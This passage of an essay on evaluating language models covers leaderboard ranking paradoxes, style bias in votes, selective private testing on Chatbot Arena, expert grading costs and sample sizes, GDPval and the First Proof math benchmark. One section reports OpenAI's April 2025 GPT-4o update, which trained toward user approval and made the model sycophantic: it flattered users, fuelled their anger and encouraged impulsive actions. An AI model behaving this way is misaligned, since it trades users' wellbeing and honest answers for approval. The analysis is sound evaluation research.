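| 20% | Accuracy | X, Y, Z |
| 20% | Completeness | Y, Z, X |
| 20% | Clarity | Z, X, Y |
| 40% | Nothing in particular | They vote at random |

X beats Y among the users who care about accuracy or clarity, who make up 40% of the total. It also gets half the votes of the 40% who choose at random, which brings its share to 60%. The other two pairs also split 60 to 40, so each of the three wins one comparison and loses one. A leaderboard would show a three-way tie, although most of these users have a clear favourite.

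In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of the 115 people who had voted at least 25 times in a public set of Chatbot Arena votes, then compared these rankings with the overall one. The average rank correlation was 0.43 using Elo ratings, which change a little after each vote, and 0.04 using Bradley–Terry strengths. They conclude that a single leaderboard is actively misleading for choosing a model.

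The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Both correlations come from the same votes, so the difference between them must come from the calculation, not people's tastes. The average user asked 59 different questions, and there were 20 models, which leaves about six comparisons per model. With so few votes, chance can greatly change a ranking, and the basic Bradley–Terry calculation gives extreme strengths to models that won or lost every time. Even users with identical tastes would have had noticeably different rankings. Rankings may also differ because people asked about different subjects, and a model may be better at history than at programming.

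If the differences were pure noise, nothing about a user could predict them. Gârbacea and colleagues tried to predict each person's ranking from the topics and writing style of their questions. For 18 users held out of the training data, the predictions had 35% less error than the average ranking under Elo and 12% less under Bradley–Terry. But the researchers also used the error on those 18 users to choose the design of their models, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is. Users' priorities very likely differ, but we can't tell from these votes by how much.

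### How style affects votes

An overall preference can also reward qualities that nobody meant to measure. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told language models to answer in either a cautious or an authoritative tone, and hid the instruction from the people who checked the answers. The researchers then checked some of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, these were the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

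| Tone | Online workers | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors in the answers where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each tone, so the rise in their column could be due to chance. They also knew what they were testing. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be due to chance, and it means the workers missed most of the errors in confident answers. Cautious answers may really have been more accurate, because they were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Across the whole experiment, the correlation between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall quality score was 0.68.

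The language models in that experiment date from 2023 or earlier, but later work has found similar problems. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked people and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers, and the ratings favoured answers with factual errors over ones that were too short or ungrammatical. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that LLM graders' preferences do not track more concrete measures of quality.

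The largest correction for style took place on Chatbot Arena itself. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that started the leaderboard added length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model. If *s* is the logarithm of a system's strength, the new formula is

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_X − *s*_Y + γ*z*))

Here *z* is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the effect of that difference on votes. For length, LMSYS divided the difference by the sum of the two lengths, so an answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts as about the same length as one of 500, while an answer of 40 counts as much longer than one of 20. The formula has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

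Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled these features in the usual way, a model whose answer is longer by one standard deviation would win about 56% of votes against an otherwise equal opponent. When the regression left out length, the coefficient for lists was much larger, at 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so that coefficient probably included much of the effect of length.

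The correction left the top model in first place but moved several others a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The corrected ranking is not necessarily the true one, because some of the extra length may be useful. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that is both longer and better because it explains its reasoning. The specialists in the study by Xu and colleagues, who knew their subjects, also tended to choose the longer answer. Because nobody assigned lengths at random, we can't tell from the votes whether people like length itself or what longer answers contain. The same uncertainty affects a later extension by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which added emojis and emotional tone to the list of features. Arena, the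 organisation that now runs the leaderboard, notes that a positive tone may go along with better answers.

### When the score becomes a target

A flawed score does more damage once developers use it to train their models. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model write answers, score them, and adjust the model to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. The score often combines several signals, so the weight given to each signal determines what the model learns.

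OpenAI described such a case in its own products. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

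Among other changes, the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that a candid answer gets 9 for correctness and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one gets 7 and 9. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the candid answer scores higher overall, 8.2 to 7.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.8 to 7.4, and training would then make flattery more common.

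OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic version. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks included no test for it. OpenAI released the version because of the good metrics, despite the testers' vague doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that concerns about behaviour can block a release even when the metrics look good.

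This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and it does not give the weights or measure how much each change contributed. User memory may also have contributed. Still, approval was probably a reasonable measure of whether people liked an answer at that moment, but it was a poor measure of whether the answer was good for them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also acknowledged that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

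Public leaderboards create a similar incentive for the industry. Singh and colleagues examined about two million Chatbot Arena votes and found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The Bradley–Terry calculation assumes that the published results are a fair sample, but they are not if a company can discard its low scores.

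How much a company gains from this is disputed. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. With 3,000 votes per version against well-matched opponents, the standard error is roughly 6 Elo points, so luck alone would add about 13 points. In its reply, Arena put the effect at around 11 points for 50 versions and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's expected win rate against an equally good model from 50% to less than 52%. It rejected a figure of more than 100 points because it came from a simulation that used an arbitrary amount of variation. Arena pointed out that the advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes come in after release.

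Arena therefore has the stronger argument about the size of the gain from luck. But it also says that any larger gain must come from a real improvement in the model, which is true only if votes measure what users need. A company that tests 27 versions will pick the one that voters like most, whether they like it for its accuracy or for its length and confident tone. New votes remove the luck but not the effect of style, because the new voters probably have the same tastes as the old ones.

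Companies can also use the votes and questions for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70%, and its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an LLM grader and no human votes. That is a fair reason not to use the result to estimate gains on the live leaderboard, but training on one source of questions still more than doubled the model's score on similar questions. The higher score by itself is little evidence of how useful the model became elsewhere.

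Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the critics worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. It also promised some changes. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would label the published score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including that Arena permanently publish every score and strictly limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

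### The case for one number

Anyone who has to choose a model needs a ranking. A hospital that can pay for only one chatbot may start with a table of twenty separate scores, but its staff will still have to weigh those scores against each other, whether or not they write the weights down. A published formula at least lets other people see the weights and object to them.

There is also good evidence that the choice of weights often matters less than the worked example suggests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank language models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73 overall, 0.79 within a category such as mathematics or programming, and 0.68 across categories. A model that does well on one test usually does well on others, so many reasonable sets of weights will produce similar rankings.

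Epoch AI uses this pattern to build a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from 41 benchmarks. One reason for building it, given in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is that each benchmark gives only a narrow picture and soon becomes too easy to separate new models. The index can link an old model to a new one through tests that other models have taken. Its basic formula, as set out in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, is

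predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This closely resembles the Bradley–Terry model, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand, because the program estimates them from the scores.

The correlations are limited evidence even about whole models. If scores were normally distributed, two benchmarks with the median correlation of 0.73 would rank about 23% of model pairs in opposite orders. Most of these would be pairs of similar ability, which are the hardest for a buyer to choose between. Epoch AI also warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, but that doesn't help a buyer choose between two models from the same month.

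Some of the remaining differences are systematic. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a statistical analysis found that one general dimension accounted for about half of the variation in benchmark scores. The next dimension was only borderline significant, but it separated Anthropic's Claude models from most others. Models that ranked high on it were good at tasks that involve acting on a computer, and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports a similar pattern, although the gap in mathematics had almost closed for the two most recent models it covered. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can have a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field, and it lets users calculate separate indices for mathematics and programming.

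It is unclear why a single dimension explains so much. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything. Or developers may work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. In that case the correlation reflects what companies have chosen to invest in and could weaken if their priorities diverged. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation.

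As with overlap metrics, even perfect agreement about whole models would be little help in judging a single answer. Stronger models may be more accurate and more complete on average, even if each model's more complete answers contain more errors. Most of the heavily weighted tests in Epoch AI's analysis also have checkable answers, as in mathematics and programming, so they do not measure whether an explanation suits its reader or omits an essential warning.

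An average can even hide unreliable answers to easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models from several companies on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks came in families of four closely related versions, and the models attempted each task repeatedly. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but on average they got every attempt at all four versions right in 85.8% of families.

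The stricter score also separated models that had looked almost identical. Their accuracy on single attempts differed by about two percentage points, while their scores for complete families ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Disagreement between graders cannot explain the gap, because these questions have answer keys. However, the researchers started only from questions that at least one model in an initial panel had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The figures therefore probably overstate how often these models would fail on ordinary text questions.

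## What it costs to write the tasks and pay the graders

An evaluator who wants to know whether an answer would satisfy a professional can hire professionals to write the tasks and grade the answers. Part of the bill comes once, and the rest comes again with every new system. For *S* systems, it is

total cost = *F* + *S* × (*n* × *k* × *g* × *h* × *w*)

where *F* is the one-off cost of recruiting experts, writing the tasks and reviewing them. The product in brackets is the cost of grading one system. It multiplies the number of prompts (*n*), the answers sampled for each prompt (*k*), the graders who judge each answer (*g*), the hours each judgement takes (*h*) and the hourly wage (*w*). Evaluators take several samples because a model rarely gives the same answer twice.

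The formula leaves out the cost of running the models, which can be tiny by comparison. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical benchmark, physicians wrote and reviewed 80 cases for about 860,000 yen (roughly $5,500). Running the commercial models cost $60 at list prices.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, September 2025) shows how quickly the costs multiply. It tests models on the kind of work that employers pay for. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and chose 44 occupations from them that earn the most in total wages and involve mostly digital work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a price quote for a customer.

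The people who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each of them wrote a request, usually attached some reference files, and supplied finished work that met the request. Other people then reviewed every task at least three times, and about five times on average. One reviewer checked that it met the project's rules, another checked that it was realistic for the occupation, and a third worked with the writer on revisions. This produced 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation.

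OpenAI had experts grade 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. A grader from the same occupation saw the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The blinding wasn't perfect, since Claude models' responses were often in the first person and Grok's occasionally included its name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested. Graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as the human expert's or better. It led on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 led on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and Claude most often because it had not followed instructions. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a longer prompt that told it to convert its files to images and inspect them, its win rate rose by five percentage points, so a better prompt could close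 part of the gap between the two models.

Those models are now old. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

### The bill for one model

OpenAI sampled each model three times per task, and three graders judged each sample, making nine comparisons per task. Over 220 tasks, that comes to 1,980 comparisons per model, or 13,860 for seven models. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work.

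Patwardhan and colleagues don't report what OpenAI paid its graders, but they estimate the cost of checking a model's work in an appendix. A grader's first look at a task took 109 minutes on average, which cost $86 at the median US wage for each occupation, or about $47 an hour. They note that this probably understates the market price because their experts were unusually experienced, so they also give the cost at an assumed wage of $100 an hour.

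| Time per comparison | Hours per model | Cost at $47 an hour | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1,980 | $94,000 | $198,000 |
| 109 minutes | 3,597 | $170,000 | $360,000 |

The lower row is probably too high, because graders presumably work faster once they know the task. Even the upper row may be too high if graders often ranked several pieces of work in one sitting. But the order of magnitude is clear. Grading all 1,320 tasks the same way would cost six times as much, or about $1.2 million per model at $100 an hour.

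### What graders earn

Pay varies far more than these two wages suggest. Most published rates come from medicine and law. In medicine, *BanTMedQA* (2026) had physicians in Bangladesh rate answers to medical questions, and *ProMedical* (2026) had ten licensed physicians compare pairs of answers against detailed criteria. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) had nurses and a doctor write model replies to patients' messages. In law, *KoBLEX* (2025) had Korean legal experts revise and evaluate questions and answers, and *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had practising lawyers judge answers to 30 legal tasks. Many of those lawyers worked for free, so *JudgmentBench* assigned a value to their time. Fortune (2026) reported the average rate advertised by Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers.

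| Source | Work | Approximate pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| *BanTMedQA* | Physicians rating answers | $2.50 |
| *ProMedical* | Physicians comparing answers | $8 |
| *KoBLEX* | Legal experts revising and evaluating | $30 |
| *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* | Clinicians writing replies | $50 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Physicians writing and reviewing cases | $69 |
| Fortune | Experts in many fields, average rate | $86 |
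| Yang and colleagues | Lawyers judging answers | $125 or $1,000 (assigned value) |

The conversions assume 120 taka and 155 yen to the dollar. Making 1,980 one-hour comparisons would cost about $5,000 at the lowest of these rates and almost $2 million at the highest, $1,000 an hour, although that rate is probably closer to what a law firm bills than to what a lawyer earns.

Graders can be good even when their pay is low in dollars. The Bangladeshi rate is about 87% of what an entry-level government physician there earns per hour. But an evaluator can't always move the work to wherever wages are lowest, because much professional knowledge is local. An excellent lawyer in Seoul may be the wrong person to judge a contract under New York law.

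The time per judgement matters as much as the wage. Yang and colleagues collected 3,069 judgements from lawyers, worth about $48,500 in total, or $16 each. Even if the lawyers' time had been worth only $125 an hour, each judgement would have taken less than eight minutes on average. Comparing two answers also took less than half as long as scoring answers with a rubric.

Hiring online workers as graders can save money. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, paid them $10 an hour, compared with $15 for doctoral students and $5 for undergraduates in the subject. At $10 an hour, GDPval's 1,980 comparisons would cost about $20,000. But in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, online workers missed most of the factual errors in answers written in an authoritative tone.

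Hiring ten workers for the price of one specialist wouldn't solve the problem, because averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, and these workers tended to make the same mistake of trusting a confident answer. Cheaper graders make sense for qualities that any reader can judge, such as whether an explanation is easy to follow. *SafeTutors* divided its checks similarly, and had undergraduates in mathematics, physics and chemistry confirm that the questions were valid in their own subject.

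### Writing the tasks

Evaluators publish less about the one-off cost of writing tasks. Brand and Burnham could not find out what OpenAI paid the people who wrote GDPval's tasks. The researchers did estimate the value of the work by multiplying the time each task takes by the median wage in its occupation. The average was $391 per task, or about $517,000 for 1,320 tasks. Commissioning that work from scratch would cost at least as much, before any reviews. But the task writers drew on work from their own careers, and reusing old work can be far cheaper.

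*Remote Labor Index* (2025) shows how much cheaper it can be to buy existing work than to commission it. The benchmark consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as product animations and interior designs, which cost an average of $633 to produce. Freelancers received an average of $41 for handing over an old work sample. At that price, 240 samples cost about $10,000 instead of $152,000. Somebody still had to remove identifying details and check that the instructions and files were complete. Brand and Burnham also worry that task creators without enough incentive may leave out some of the nuance of real work.

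Writing new tasks is expensive even when the tasks take little time to complete. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at Mercor. Candidates had an interview of 30 to 45 minutes, and the best then took a paid test in writing prompts and rubrics. Those who passed wrote prompts based on their daily work and found or made the accompanying documents. After a reviewer approved a prompt, the expert wrote a rubric, with about 15 criteria on average, and a reviewer checked that too. The process involved 137 experts and produced 400 secret cases and 100 public ones.

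Mercor has said it spent more than $500,000 on the first version, which had 200 tasks, or over $2,500 per task. A professional would need about 2.7 hours to do the average task in the later version, which is worth $270 at $100 an hour. Making a good test of a piece of work can therefore cost about nine times as much as doing the work.

Other projects have reported similar effort. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 accepted rubrics. At the study's rate of $100 an hour, their time was worth about $92,000. *ProfBench* (2025) had 38 professionals write 80 tasks, each with 15 to 60 criteria, and often paid them more per hour than a full-time job in their field pays.

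This spending makes later grading cheap for Mercor. A language model applies the rubrics, so Bencheck and colleagues can test a new system with no additional human work. GDPval, by contrast, needs a new set of expert comparisons for each model. If its 220 graded tasks had also cost $2,500 each, the one-off cost would have been $550,000. At $198,000 per model, grading would have cost more than that by the third model.

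The one-off cost may also come back. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that benchmarks wear out as models improve. In their model, a task's power to separate the best systems is

*d* = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where θ is the difficulty of the task, *c* is the ability of the best systems, and *z* runs from 0 to 1 according to how far developers or their models have already been exposed to the task. The function φ is highest when θ equals *c*. A task that every good model can do tells an evaluator nothing about which is best, and neither does one that they all fail. As *c* rises, the evaluator has to keep buying harder tasks. Esposito and Zhang expect the price of those tasks to rise faster and faster, because fewer and fewer people can write them.

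That last step is an assumption of the model. The supporting evidence is pay data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, another company that supplies expert labour. They earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. Harder tasks therefore cost more per hour, but the difference is moderate, and pay by difficulty can't show that costs will accelerate as models improve. Any acceleration would probably come mostly from the number of hours, as experts repeatedly discard draft tasks that the models can already do.

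GDPval's tasks can stay useful for longer because its graders compare answers in pairs. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that once models regularly beat the human work, evaluators can compare new models with a strong older model instead. These comparisons still require paid graders.

### How many judgements a conclusion needs

An evaluator could cut the bill by asking for fewer judgements. How many are enough depends on the size of the difference. Suppose one system truly beats another in a share ½ + δ of comparisons. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard approximation for the number of judgements needed to tell this from an even split:

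*N* ≈ (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / (4δ²)

The value of *z*₁ sets the risk of a false alarm, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of *z*₂ sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. If the true win rate is 55%, δ is 0.05, and 80% power takes (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × 0.05²) = 784 judgements.

| True win rate | Judgements for 80% power | Judgements for 90% power | Cost of 80% power at $100 each |
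|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 87 | 117 | $8,700 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 | $19,600 |
| 55% | 784 | 1,051 | $78,400 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,567 | $490,000 |

Halving a win rate's margin over 50% quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it, and with it the cost of grading. Large differences need relatively few observations: *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models favour their own medical answers, put the number at about 114 for a win rate of 65% at 90% power. Almost no one who pays experts by the hour could afford to detect a win rate of 52%.

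These numbers are for decisive judgements. For GPT-5.2 Pro, 14% of comparisons on GDPval were ties, and at that rate an evaluator would need about 912 comparisons to get 784 decisive ones. Comparing two models through a common human opponent, as GDPval does, is also less efficient than comparing them directly. Detecting a five-point difference between their win rates, such as the gain from GPT-5's new prompt, takes about 1,570 judgements of each. The number is somewhat lower if both do the same tasks, because a hard task then affects both. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can account for this when estimating statistical power.

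Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that had each received at least 200 decisive votes. For the median pair, 26 votes would have given 90% power. But six of the 34 pairs were within ten points of an even split, and the typical one of these needed about 500 votes. Lee concludes that an inconclusive result often means the evaluator collected too few judgements, and is not evidence that two models are equally good. Six pairs are a small sample, but this conclusion follows from the formula alone.

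To plan a study, Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements and putting the result into the formula. In one of his examples, a pilot of 50 judgements gives a win rate of 56%, which implies that the study needs about 731 judgements. That estimate is unreliable, because the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 42% to 70%, so the number needed could be anything from under 100 to infinity. A pilot can reveal a huge difference, but otherwise the evaluator does better to decide in advance how large a difference would change a decision, and to plan for enough judgements to detect it.

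### Repeated judgements of the same task

The formula for how many comparisons are needed to detect a win rate of 55% applies only if the judgements are independent. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model are more than the formula requires, but they include nine judgements of each task, which are not independent. If a model misunderstands a tax question, it will probably do so in all three samples, and all three graders will mark it down.

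Statisticians measure this with the *within-task correlation*, ρ, which is 0 if judgements of the same task have no more in common than judgements of different tasks, and 1 if they are always identical. With *m* judgements per task, the number of independent judgements they are worth is

effective number = total ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4, and the 1,980 comparisons carry about as much information as 580 independent ones. That is too few for 80% power at a true win rate of 55%. The value of 0.3 is an assumption, though a more sensible one than zero. Using a single value is also a simplification, since two graders of the same sample should agree more than two graders of different samples.

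The correction changes how to read GDPval's main result. Treating all 1,980 comparisons as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 45.4% to 49.8% for Claude Opus 4.1, which suggests that it fell just short of matching or beating the experts half the time. With 580 effective comparisons, the interval is 43.5% to 51.7%, and the question is open. (If an evaluator cared only about these 220 tasks, and not about professional work of this kind in general, the narrower interval would be closer to the truth.)

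GDPval's results for single occupations are much less precise. Each rests on five tasks and 45 comparisons per model, which carry about as much information as 13 independent comparisons, so the margin of error is roughly 27 percentage points either way. A law firm can't learn much from the charts of win rates by occupation about which model does legal work better.

Lee found almost no effect from correlation within prompts on Chatbot Arena because visitors rarely enter the same prompt. The finding doesn't apply to a fixed set of tasks with nine judgements each.

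### More tasks or more graders

Adding graders to the same tasks soon stops helping. With ρ at 0.3, the effective number of judgements for 220 tasks can never exceed 220 ÷ 0.3, or about 733, however many graders OpenAI hires, so it could not reach 784. Judging each of the 1,320 tasks once would instead give 1,320 independent judgements, more than twice as many as the existing grading gives, from a third fewer comparisons. Each comparison would take longer because every grader would be new to the task, but even at 109 minutes each, the total would be about 2,400 hours.

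This works for OpenAI because it had already paid for the other 1,100 tasks. An evaluator who still has to write the tasks faces a trade-off, and for a fixed budget the best number of judgements per task is

*m* = √((cost of a task ÷ cost of a judgement) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If a task costs $2,500 to write, each judgement costs $100 and ρ is 0.3, the best number of judgements per task is 7.6, close to GDPval's nine. But that assumes the evaluator will test only one system. If the same task is used to test seven systems, the writing cost falls to $357 per system, and the best number drops to about three. The more often a team plans to reuse its tasks, the more it should spend on writing them and the less on repeated grading.

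Evaluators also have good reason to use more graders. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that if a grader favors one system, adding tasks does not remove that bias, and only adding other graders does. In one of its calculations, two graders who each judge 30 items are as reliable as one grader who judges 77. The study measured language models as graders, but the algebra applies equally to people. An evaluator can give each task to one grader and still use many graders across the whole set, though this requires recruiting and training more people.

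Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, simulated thousands of ways to divide a budget between items and raters, using existing ratings of whether comments and chatbot replies were toxic, offensive or unsafe. Adding items helped most when the aim was to match the majority's verdict, but capturing the range of opinion often took more than ten raters per item. About 1,000 ratings could be enough if the split suited the aim. People disagree about offensiveness partly because they have different values, and it is unclear how far this applies to a price quote or a spreadsheet. Where it does, grading would be expensive, since having ten experts grade just one sample for each of 220 tasks would cost $220,000.

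### Who can afford it

A small team can afford experts if the subject is narrow and the differences between models are large. A hospital comparing two chatbots' advice could detect a win rate of 65% with 87 physician judgements on separate questions, for less than $10,000. Tests on GDPval's scale cost much more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a public leaderboard for AI agents whose 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, cost $40,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 400 one-hour expert comparisons, enough to detect a win rate of about 57% for a single pair of models.

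Outsiders therefore tend to use cheaper substitutes. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval on the public tasks. Brand and Burnham explain that this version uses Gemini 3 Pro to compare the models' work and includes no human work, so the results rank models against one another but don't show how any of them compares with a professional. OpenAI also cites cost as the reason for offering an automated grader. The grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

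For a large developer's final test before a release, these costs are small compared with the cost of training the model, so lack of money is a poor excuse for skipping expert grading. Mercor's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy* reports that the company pays experts more than $4 million a day for training models. At that rate, the $198,000 needed to grade one model on GDPval equals about 70 minutes of payments.

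That argument is less convincing for the many versions that a developer tries before a release. Grading 27 of them, the number that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, would cost over $5 million, and each round would hold up the next decision. A university, a regulator or a hospital has no training budget to compare the cost with. Esposito and Zhang describe this as a public-goods problem. A trustworthy benchmark helps everyone who buys or regulates AI, but whoever pays for it gets only a fraction of that value, so private companies spend less on benchmarks than would be best for society.

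The companies that can most easily pay for tasks and graders also sell models. Esposito and Zhang warn that a developer can bias a benchmark through its choice of tasks, without changing any scores. OpenAI paid for GDPval and reported that a competitor's model came first, which is evidence against crude bias in that case. Even so, OpenAI chose the occupations and has kept 1,100 of the 1,320 tasks private.

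## How long human grading takes

Expert grading takes time as well as money, and a bigger budget shortens the wait only up to a point. If the judgements need *H* hours of work in total, and *G* graders each work *h* hours a day, then roughly

days until results = preparation + *H* ÷ (*G* × *h*) + editing

Hiring more graders shortens the time spent grading. But graders can't usefully split a single judgement, and in a specialised field only a few people may be able to make it. GDPval's comparisons take over an hour each, but they can be divided among many professionals. Research proofs are much harder to divide this way, so First Proof, the benchmark of unpublished research problems, is a good test of how fast careful grading can be.

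### The first two batches

The first batch of *First Proof* questions, in February 2026, had no formal grading. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February. For a week, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, and mathematicians then discussed the solutions on a message board. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, as did about six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia, though experts disagreed about one of the six. In *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, Moskowitz reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. The organisers also couldn't always tell how much help an AI system had received from people.

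For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees. They announced the batch on 14 March and collected problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. In late April, the contributors tried their problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two problems because the answers followed quickly from existing papers. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten.

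From 28 May to 1 June, the organisers gave four systems 24 hours each to solve all ten, with no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call public models many times and have them check one another's work. Thirty referees, three for each problem, then met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. They knew the solutions only by random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger. At least two referees reported on each solution, and the editors turned the reports into one of four verdicts:

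- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining disagreements are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** the solution has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but repairing its execution would take significant effort.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two verdicts counted as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions mattered most. When referees asked where it lay, the editors told them that a solution needed only minor revisions if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction. One ChatGPT solution credited a result to the wrong paper, which the referees considered easy to fix, and it passed. A solution to problem 10 had the right approach, but a referee thought an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite it, and it failed.

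The test is practical, but it lets a pass depend on a repair that nobody has carried out. A pass also doesn't mean a journal would accept the proof, because the editors told referees not to fail correct mathematics for bad writing or missing citations. One passing solution to problem 2 copied parts of a published paper almost line by line without citing it.

Abouzaid and colleagues published the verdicts on 10 June:

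| System | Flawless | Minor | Major | Reject | Computing bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

In total, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because errors on OpenAI's servers left it without an answer to problem 6. Momus's developers also reported technical faults during its run. ChatGPT solved as many problems as the UCLA harness for about a fortieth of the price. ProofCouncil solved one more, but it also spent $951 on problem 4, which no system solved.

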